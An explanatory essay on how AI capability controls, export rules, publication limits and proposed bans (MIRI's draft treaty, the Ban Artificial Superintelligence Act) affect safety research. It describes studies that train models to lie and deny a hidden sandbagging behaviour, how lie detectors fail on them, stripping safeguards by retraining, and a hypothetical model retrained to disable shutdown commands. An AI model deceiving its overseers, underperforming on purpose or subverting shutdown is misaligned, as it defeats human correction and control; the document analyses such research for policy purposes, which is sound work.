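# How to restrict AI capabilities and publication without restricting safety research

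## What AI restrictions cover and why they catch safety research

Governments, AI companies, scientific journals and research funders restrict artificial intelligence. Some restrictions are capability controls, which are rules or technical measures that limit what developers may build AI systems to do, what the systems will do for users, or who may have them. Others are publication limits, which delay or forbid the release of research results, code, data or trained models, or require edits before release. The usual motives are fear of misuse, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and fear that a rival country or company will catch up.

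Both kinds of restriction tend to affect people they weren't aimed at. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had Chinese labs in mind when it limited the help its Claude Fable 5 would give with building advanced AI, but the loudest complaints came from Western AI researchers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*. AI safety researchers are especially exposed because much of their daily work looks like what the rules forbid.

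### Where a restriction can bite

AI restrictions can apply to the computing power, data and training methods that developers need to build a model. They can also apply to the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, to how people use the model, and to the papers they write about it.

Restrictions on chips and computing are mostly set by law. Since 19 November 2026, US exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office that issued the rule, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to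 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies that may not buy the chips from renting them in a third country.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run and alter the model. The same US rule removed a January 2025 export control on certain weights, which the government had never meant to enforce after that May. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research, does restrict some weights. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) sets the terms for scientists who have NIH's permission to use protected human genetic data. They may train generative models on the data if NIH approves that use, but they may share the weights only with collaborators who hold the same permission, and they may not keep the model after the project closes. NIH is concerned about privacy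 because a model can leak its training data.

Most restrictions on training data are ones that developers impose on themselves. The makers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of a large class of viruses (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). Both models did worse on virus-related tests as a result, which is desirable for biosecurity.

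A company can also limit what a finished model will do for users. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model would help review and patch code but would refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, working demonstrations that a flaw is open to attack. It planned to relax this restriction for defenders within weeks. Some companies restrict who can use a model. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's notice about a TIME article, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples.

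Restrictions can also cover algorithms and papers. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published Microsoft-led work showing that AI protein-design tools could rework toxins such as ricin so that the screening software of DNA-synthesis companies missed them. The researchers withheld some of their data and code. Anyone who wants access applies to a nonprofit, stating their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

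### Why safety research resembles the work under restriction

Safety research is work meant to find, understand or reduce the harm AI systems may do, including tests for dangerous abilities. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. Restrictions catch safety research because the distinction depends on the work's purpose. An official or an automated filter can identify a training run, a dataset or a chat request much more easily than the purpose behind it.

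Safety research also faces a different burden of proof from mainstream AI research, one that pushes researchers towards methods that look bad. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. The 0.1% of cases a system fails on a safety test are therefore more informative than its 99.9% score, and to find them researchers have to search as an attacker would.

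Testing models for dangerous abilities is the clearest case of safety research that AI restrictions can catch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes much of AI safety research as risk evaluation, including evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Simply asking a model to do something reveals little, because it may refuse to do things it is able to do, so testers try to draw the ability out. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with weights that anyone may download, it reported that copies it had deliberately trained further in a harmful direction did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this test and also notes that malicious users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. The two operations are technically much the same, but they differ in who runs them and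 what happens to the altered copy.

Research on deception can involve building a deceptive model on purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested whether lie detectors for AI models work. These detectors look for signs of lying in a model's written reasoning, its internal activity or the probabilities it gives to different answers. The three researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to lie. They wrote a description of a hidden behaviour, such as doing badly at maths whenever the question is in English, and generated about 2,000 questions to bring it out. They recorded a model's answers when it was shown the description, had a second model tidy them, and then trained the first model on the tidied answers without the description. The trained model behaved that way unprompted and denied it when asked.

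Training models to lie exposed a weakness in lie detectors that a gentler test had hidden, though out of context it reads like sabotage. On models that had only been told to lie, detectors relying on internal activity or answer probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On models trained to lie, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning held up, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed the lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) claims that nobody can develop detection methods without having built a deceptive system. That is probably too strong, since researchers can build a detector using instructed lies alone, but they need a model trained to lie to find out that the detector fails on one.

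The third case is less dramatic and probably more common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists this method among the mechanisms for aligning AI with human values. It also did much to turn raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. A model that follows instructions better is safer in one sense, but it is also more useful, including to criminals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some work on making AI do as its users intend may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It concludes that papers on such methods should include a short assessment of how bad actors might use them, but not that the work should stop.

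This is called dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Starace and colleagues call deception research inherently dual-use and would classify it by the harm it could enable, regardless of the researcher's intent. A rule based only on activity will catch all three of these cases, but a rule based on stated purpose will let through anyone who claims an acceptable purpose.

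### What openness buys and what it gives away

Publication limits can also harm safety research, because it depends on outside researchers checking it. In the lie-detector study, Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier detector by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while raising a false alarm on 1% of honest answers. Because the detector's developers had released their code, Cooney and colleagues could rerun it. They found an error in the part that sets the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the detector caught only 73.2% of lies.

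They could also examine seven families of deceptive models that other groups had built and posted online. For most of these, they found little evidence that the models believed anything other than what they said, so earlier experiments may have tested lie detectors on models that were not lying. Without the weights, nobody outside the original teams could have run those checks. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that open weights let more people probe a model for flaws, which makes finding them more likely but not certain.

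The same openness helps attackers. They can practice on an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose owners would notice the probing. Nobody can recall the weights after release. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual misusers but not someone who has already saved the file. A paper can have the same problem on a smaller scale, as the ricin work did, because explaining how screening fails also shows readers how to get past it. Microsoft and its partners kept the flaw secret until a patch was in wide use, then consulted government agencies and biosecurity bodies about what to publish. Some people wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

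If a paper publishes its findings but withholds its code, readers can't check the code for mistakes like the one in the lie detector.

### Too broad and too narrow

A rule is too broad when it stops work its drafters did not mean to restrict, and sometimes this is simply a mistake. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, issued a handbook for its 2026 meeting that tied paper submissions to US sanctions. Two days later the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers, according to Caixin Global (2026). NeurIPS then apologised. After a misunderstanding with its lawyers, it had linked to a government sanctions tool that covered far more than the conference was legally required to follow.

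A rule can be too broad and too narrow at the same time, and the exclusions from Evo 2's training data are an example. The model was trained without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. If the aim was to keep the model from helping anyone design a human pathogen, that exclusion is very broad. It covers the viruses of wheat, oysters and mushrooms as well as influenza, and a plant scientist working on crop disease presumably gets a worse tool with no gain in security.

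Yet the exclusion also failed at its purpose. A team that overlapped with Bloomfield and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better than the original at predicting both unseen human-virus sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Because the original was the cut-down model, this shows only that some of the ability came back. Still, a person with bad intentions and access to public sequence data could try the same thing.

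The two problems need different fixes. Shortening the list of excluded viruses would help the plant scientist but do nothing about retraining. Hindering retraining requires controlling who can obtain either the most dangerous data or the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues would control the data, leaving the vast majority of biological data unrestricted and reserving the tightest controls for results showing what makes a virus with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

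### Marginal risk

Whether a restriction is justified depends on what people can already get without the restricted item. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible with available alternatives. AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a newsletter post introducing a paper on the subject, compares open models with closed ones and with existing technology such as web search. The same comparison applies to a paper or a dataset. If the information is already public, suppressing one more copy prevents very little harm and still hinders researchers.

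Companies argue this way too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a technique for bypassing the models' safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

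Marginal risk is difficult to use for two reasons. First, it depends on the baseline. An open-weight model adds a good deal of risk compared with an equally capable closed model whose owner watches for abuse, because nobody is watching the open one, but it adds almost none compared with another open-weight model of equal ability. Second, small increases add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose that a certain kind of attack succeeds one time in ten with today's tools, and that each new model raises the chance by one percentage point. Each release looks acceptable compared with the one before, but after ten of them the attack succeeds one time in five, a doubling that nobody approved. A drafter who uses marginal risk therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with recent models.

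### The order of the decisions

When someone drafts a restriction, their early choices limit the later ones. The drafter first decides whether to write a broad rule or target a few systems and activities. They then choose the trigger that brings a system, a person or a piece of work under the rule, such as an amount of computing or a tested ability. They have to define safety research before they can decide which researchers or activities to exempt and how to protect people acting in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of their accounts. They also have to consider foreign researchers separately, because export law can bar them from work that their colleagues may do. For publications, the drafter has to know what the law allows and how earlier attempts at secrecy turned out before deciding what to leave out of a particular paper or dataset. For models, they decide what the public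 version will refuse and who may have more access after a check of identity and purpose. Once the rule is in force, someone has to measure whom it stops and whom it misses.

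## Choosing between a broad rule and a targeted one

A rule can restrict a whole field or only the parts that look dangerous. A broad rule might cover all research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. A targeted rule might cover only data on how viruses evade immunity, or only help with writing exploits. Some people think most restrictions on AI research and models do more harm than good, and want openness instead. Supporters of broad rules, targeted rules and openness disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether it would keep improving if developers couldn't get more computing power, and how much useful work a restriction would stop.

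### The case for a broad rule

The most detailed proposal for a broad rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

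The draft would cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Governments would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers were using for near-frontier models in mid-2025. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

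A cap on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a job that takes 16 chips today would take one chip in about two and a half years, and regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the top of that range the same reduction would take about eight months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

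Some evidence for this comes from outside MIRI. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for training, while Llama used 30.8 million on better chips, and DeepSeek's model performed as well or better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the company's chief executive said its real problem was the ban on advanced chips, so limits on computing do hurt. But they don't stop progress, and MIRI concludes that a treaty has to restrict research as well.

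Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it would have to be somewhat broad within the field.

### What Article VIII would restrict

The research restrictions are in Article VIII of the draft, which exists in two versions. The earlier one, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts five kinds of research:

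1. Improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, the most advanced models of the day, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use.
2. Methods for training a model across scattered computers, or on hardware that consumers can buy.
3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

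Most of these items protect the cap on computation. A developer who trained a model across scattered computers would avoid data-centre inspections, and more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. The item on training methods goes far beyond that. Read literally, it covers a change in training that only makes the finished chatbot cheaper to run.

The November 2025 version is narrower. Scher and colleagues dropped the separate item on other approaches to AI, though they left room to restrict such work if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. They also limited the item on training methods to improvements that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed to get there. This excludes a lot of routine work, but a researcher can't tell from the text whether the item covers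 her project, because somebody has to decide what counts as significant.

That job would go to a Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical body. The division would sort all restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue *controlled* research, but their government would have to monitor it and open it to the division for review. *Banned* research ("prohibited" in the later version) would be illegal throughout the coalition. Article VIII gives no test for deciding which class a project belongs in.

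The draft would bar countries from assisting or sharing banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A university could not run a seminar on a banned training method, and a journal could not print a paper about one. The list is long because AI projects cross borders. A company in one country might employ someone in a second who runs chips in a third, and MIRI wants each government to be responsible for stopping its part. MIRI cites as one precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons information secret by default.

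The Research Controls division could also redraw the boundaries if conditions changed or a researcher asked. In urgent cases the head of the technical body could redraw them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Acting this quickly makes sense if a dangerous discovery can appear without warning, but it also means that a doctoral student's topic could become illegal overnight, three years into a thesis.

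### Where safety research would stand

Article VIII of the draft permits and encourages work on single-purpose AI, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided that the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

Safety research has no such clause. The closest provision is in the article on training, which lets the technical body make exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In the website version (If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*), an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. In the later version, the head of the technical body decides, subject to the council's veto. The list of exceptions is open-ended, so a team working on making models safer could ask for one but would not be entitled to it.

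The treaty would hardly affect some safety researchers, such as those who study how an existing model works internally or test it for deception, because they aren't improving a training method. But it could cause problems for research on training models to behave better. For example, if reinforcement learning from human feedback were first proposed under this treaty, it would probably count as restricted research, because it also makes models more useful.

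Even a safety method that clearly fell outside Article VIII would face a second restriction. Training runs above 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, may use only techniques on the technical body's approved list. The inventors of a new method could try it on small models, but the body would have to add it to the list before they could test it on larger ones.

This is awkward for MIRI because its plan depends on safety research succeeding. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is a strong field that has been solving problems for years. Anyone who adapts the draft should add an explicit clause for alignment research.

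A deeper disagreement is about what safety researchers need. Scher and colleagues think researchers need time, and that a long pause would let them work carefully. Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can safely hand the work to stronger AI systems, since those systems might be untrustworthy. Others think researchers need capable models, both as subjects for experiments and as assistants, and that a halt would give them plenty of time but leave them without good enough models. Which side is right probably depends on whether the problems that matter already show up in today's models, and nobody has settled that.

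### The case for naming the hazards

People who favour targeted rules want whoever proposes a restriction to justify it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only where they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Regulators would have to weigh proven risks against benefits. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly propose putting the tightest controls on a small class of virus data.

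Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made a similar distinction when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the filters on cybersecurity and biology requests frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent, since users could see when a filter applied. He objected to the limits on AI research, which at first made the model less useful without the user's knowledge. They looked to him more like protection of Anthropic's lead than safety.

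A rule that targets a named hazard is practical because most researchers can tell whether it applies to them. A rule about virus data, for example, doesn't apply to someone who studies deception in language models. If the drafters make a mistake, it affects only one area of science, and they can fix it without renegotiating everything else.

But a list covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and it gives people a reason to describe their work as something else. Scher and colleagues defined AI broadly with this in mind. They argue that if a treaty covered only machine learning, researchers might develop another kind of AI that didn't technically meet the definition and race ahead with that.

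They also think waiting for proof is dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. By the time a regulator has proof, the model already exists, and Barnett points out that no country could then convince its rivals that it had deleted every copy. This is the best argument against a targeted rule for general-purpose models. It is much weaker for hazards that experts can describe in advance, and a list seems clearly better for those.

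A drafter could also choose a middle option and ban specific lines of research into better algorithms while allowing the rest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes this among the measures a halt might need. It grades the measure's readiness as medium, meaning that it would take significant work to put into practice. Tracking the movements and employers of key researchers gets the top grade because it faces no technical obstacle. A government could therefore start tracking AI researchers well before it could identify which of their ideas were dangerous.

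### The case for openness

Supporters of openness worry most about who will end up controlling AI. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that open science and democracy both rest on distrust of concentrated power, and that the incentives of a few organisations are moving AI towards concentration. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, and the universities where much of modern AI began can barely get access to that much computing power. Lambert expects that governments will not leave such a powerful technology under one company's control for long. He predicts they will want either to run it themselves or to have it open, and he thinks open is far safer.

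A second argument is that restrictions achieve little because rivals catch up. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind Anthropic's best and open ones less than a year behind. If so, a ban would only delay the problem briefly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at about six months and expects it to stay there.

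Restrictions can also limit what the people who impose them learn about AI models. American security researchers and government evaluators can now examine and test open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that if the United States restricted these models, they would still be available to everyone else, and Americans would know less about them.

The argument about rivals is strong against a restriction that one country or company adopts alone, and MIRI agrees with it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that the restriction has to be worldwide, while Schneier concludes that restriction isn't much use. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a worldwide agreement doesn't exist, so a drafter should assume for now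 that rivals will catch up.

A delay is still useful if somebody has a plan for it. Microsoft and its partners used one to get a patch for the DNA-screening flaw widely adopted. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who is neutral on open weights, thinks six months would let the owners of trustworthy closed models warn people and prepare.

Both sides say they want to prevent concentrated power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for monitoring chips and tracking researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They may be right, but their treaty would still give two governments a veto over what AI researchers in every member country may study. That offers little reassurance to anyone who shares Konwinski's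 distrust of gated authority.

### Small experiments and university labs

A broad rule on research works only as well as it is enforced, and research into algorithms is hard to detect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the computation and hardware involved. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100 GPUs.

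The estimate is rough. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, and only experiments that worked well enough to publish. Counting failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would raise the hardware requirement. But researchers working under a cap would economise, so more than half of the innovations might have been possible. The hardware used for each innovation has also roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would restrict innovation more than it would have in the past.

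For a regulator, the trouble is that eight chips are easy to hide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's finding and calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable": it is more than ordinary consumers own, but no known method could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Scher goes on to list 28 measures that could help governments verify a restriction on research:

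- Eight are aimed at secret projects, and include protection for whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors. They include resident auditors, automatic review of code, monitoring software on staff computers, and official review of research plans and of papers before publication.
- Five check what known chips are doing, for example by reviewing training code for new methods.
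- Three try to prevent the development or spread of AI systems that could do the research themselves, and the spread of algorithms and data.

Barnett's finding supports MIRI's claim that a limit on computing alone won't hold, since people would go on finding better algorithms with the hardware they were allowed to keep. But it also means that small experiments would escape a ban on the research itself, at least if the experimenters were determined and kept quiet.

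The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that this is about what a well-funded university lab has. To find experiments that need eight chips, inspectors would have to look below that limit, at practically every lab that trains its own models, including those in universities.

These checks would fall disproportionately on safety researchers. Scher would concentrate them on "high-risk" organisations and people, including those whose legitimate work resembles restricted research. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* would likewise have each country set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring areas, and training models to behave better is about the closest such area. Scher acknowledges that officials could misuse such measures to suppress legitimate research, or could damage permitted research by implementing them badly.

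A ban could still prevent a good deal of research without catching anyone, because most companies, investors and scientists obey the law. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail at scale, so researchers eventually have to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. A government could reasonably rely on the law and on monitoring large clusters, and leave the eight-chip labs alone. But a criminal penalty deters cautious people most, including safety researchers who aren't sure whether the ban covers their work.

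This reasoning assumes that humans do the research. Scher expects that by the time any treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Interviews, whistleblowers and professional norms would then matter less, and control over chips would matter more.

### A worked comparison

The choice between a broad and a targeted rule depends on a few quantities that a drafter can at least try to estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a targeted rule stops 60% of hazardous work and 5% of safety work, while a broad rule stops 95% of hazardous work and 60% of safety work. Let H be the harm that all the hazardous work would do if nobody stopped it, and S the good that all the safety work would do.

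The net benefit is 0.60H − 0.05S for the targeted rule and 0.95H − 0.60S for the broad rule. The broad rule therefore prevents 0.35H more harm but also 0.55S more good, so it is better only if H is more than about 1.6 times S (0.55/0.35). If people evade the targeted rule by relabelling their work, so that it stops only 40% of the hazardous work, the broad rule prevents 0.55H more harm and is better if H is greater than S.

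Other changes to the assumptions move the answer just as much:

| Invented assumption | Hazardous work stopped (targeted / broad) | Safety work stopped (targeted / broad) | Broad rule wins if H/S is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% / 95% | 5% / 60% | 1.6 |
| Relabelling weakens the targeted rule | 40% / 95% | 5% / 60% | 1.0 |
| Small experiments escape the broad rule | 60% / 75% | 5% / 60% | 3.7 |
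| Rivals elsewhere do half of what either rule stops | 30% / 47.5% | 5% / 60% | 3.1 |
| An exemption halves the safety work lost to the broad rule | 60% / 95% | 5% / 30% | 0.7 |

People who favor openness can use the same calculation. In the starting case, the targeted rule beats no rule if H is more than a twelfth of S, while the broad rule does so only if H is at least 0.63 times S. So someone who wants no restrictions must believe either that the hazards are very small or that even a targeted rule would stop far less than 60% of them.

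The sum omits medicines and other benefits of ordinary AI research, as well as the cost of the surveillance that a broad rule might need. It also counts all hazardous work as equally bad, although the few people who evade a broad rule may be the most dangerous. If AI might kill everyone, H is enormous, but S is enormous too if safety research could prevent that, so the size of the danger doesn't settle the sum.

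The most serious omission is that H and S are not independent. Stopping safety work today makes later AI systems more dangerous, including those that developers build legally after the rule ends. A broad rule can make up for this by delaying dangerous AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous AI would arrive in 5 years under the targeted rule and in 15 under the broad one. Safety researchers working at 95% of their normal rate under the targeted rule would get 4.75 years' worth of work done first. At 40% under the broad rule, they would get 6 years' worth done, and the world would be better prepared despite the losses.

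At these rates, the broad rule produces more safety research than the targeted one only if it lengthens the available time by a factor of more than about 2.4. A worldwide treaty that held for decades would easily do that. If a single country adopted the broad rule and its rivals got there after 6 years, its researchers would have done 2.4 years' worth of work, about half of what they would have done under the targeted rule.

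## Defining what triggers the rule

Broad and targeted rules both need a trigger, and drafters have mostly used four: the amount of computing used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, the kind of work a person is doing, and the size of the developer. These triggers affect safety researchers very differently. A doctoral student who has trained a small model to lie is far below any computing threshold in current use, but her model may have an ability that a rule based on abilities forbids.

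### Computing used in training

Computing thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can estimate the total for a training run before it starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

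The great advantage of this trigger is that a company knows before it spends the money whether it needs permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses it for a temporary pause. The bill would halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

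A computing threshold exempts most university research, including most experiments on deception, because the models are small. It covers the safety teams at the largest companies. For outside researchers who work on large models, the effect depends on whether the rule applies to training runs or to finished systems. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B for an afternoon takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations, so a limit on new runs would not cover it. But the model was originally trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the rule applies to finished systems and counts retraining as development, the pause would stop an outside researcher from trying a safety method on a copy of the model.

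These thresholds go out of date quickly. DeepSeek-V3, which performed as well as Llama or better, uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The pause would therefore cover the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start of 2025 will take 10²⁵ by early 2027. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

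Somebody therefore has to keep updating the threshold. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition by rule, which Congress would have to approve. Requiring approval keeps an agency from quietly extending its own authority, but it is slow, and developers might well make a new threshold obsolete before Congress approves it.

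### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried a threshold that would partly adjust itself. It issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to many countries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the control would have begun at 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times what it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have exported weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

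The rule also exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model had passed 10²⁶ operations. The cutoff for the second exemption rises whenever a better open-weight model is released, without anyone amending the rule. Suppose two closed models, both over the threshold, score 100 and 90 on some agreed scale, and the best open model scores 85. Both closed models need a licence. If a company then releases an open model that scores 95, the closed model at 90 stops needing one that day. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, as Scott Alexander estimates, a closed model would need a licence for about six months.

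This turns marginal risk into a legal test, since guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a stronger model. It would also have spared everyone who does safety research on open-weight models. But it compares each model with the latest release instead of a fixed starting point, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues warn about. A Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing the weights of a stronger model. "Less powerful" is also hard to apply, because a closed model can be worse than an open one at most things but better at virology.

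Nobody found out how this would work in practice, because exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and by then the government had decided not to enforce it. The Bureau removed the control on weights in its November 2026 rule on renting chips remotely.

### Tested ability

An ability trigger directly addresses what people are worried about. If a model can help someone make a weapon, it doesn't matter how many operations its training took. The main part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this approach and would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence.

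The definition changed during drafting. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September set a higher threshold. Stan reports that a system counts if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is close to the definition in MIRI's draft treaty.

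Neither half is easy to test. The result for the first depends on which humans the tester compares the model with and how she counts domains, and nobody can safely test the second. The bill therefore also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that the bill lists six of these and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, including inside a company.

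The list begins with a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said the ban would also cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

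People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for research.

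### Three projects under the Act

Suppose a university team wants to know why some models resist being shut down. They take an open-weight model with a billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, and retrain it until it reliably disables a shutdown command in a simulated office. The original training took 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the pause threshold, and the model is nowhere near superhuman. But it subverts shutdown commands and may deceive people to do so. The team has therefore developed and possesses a system with a forbidden trait, and whoever gave them the grant has funded it. The rule would also cover the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie.

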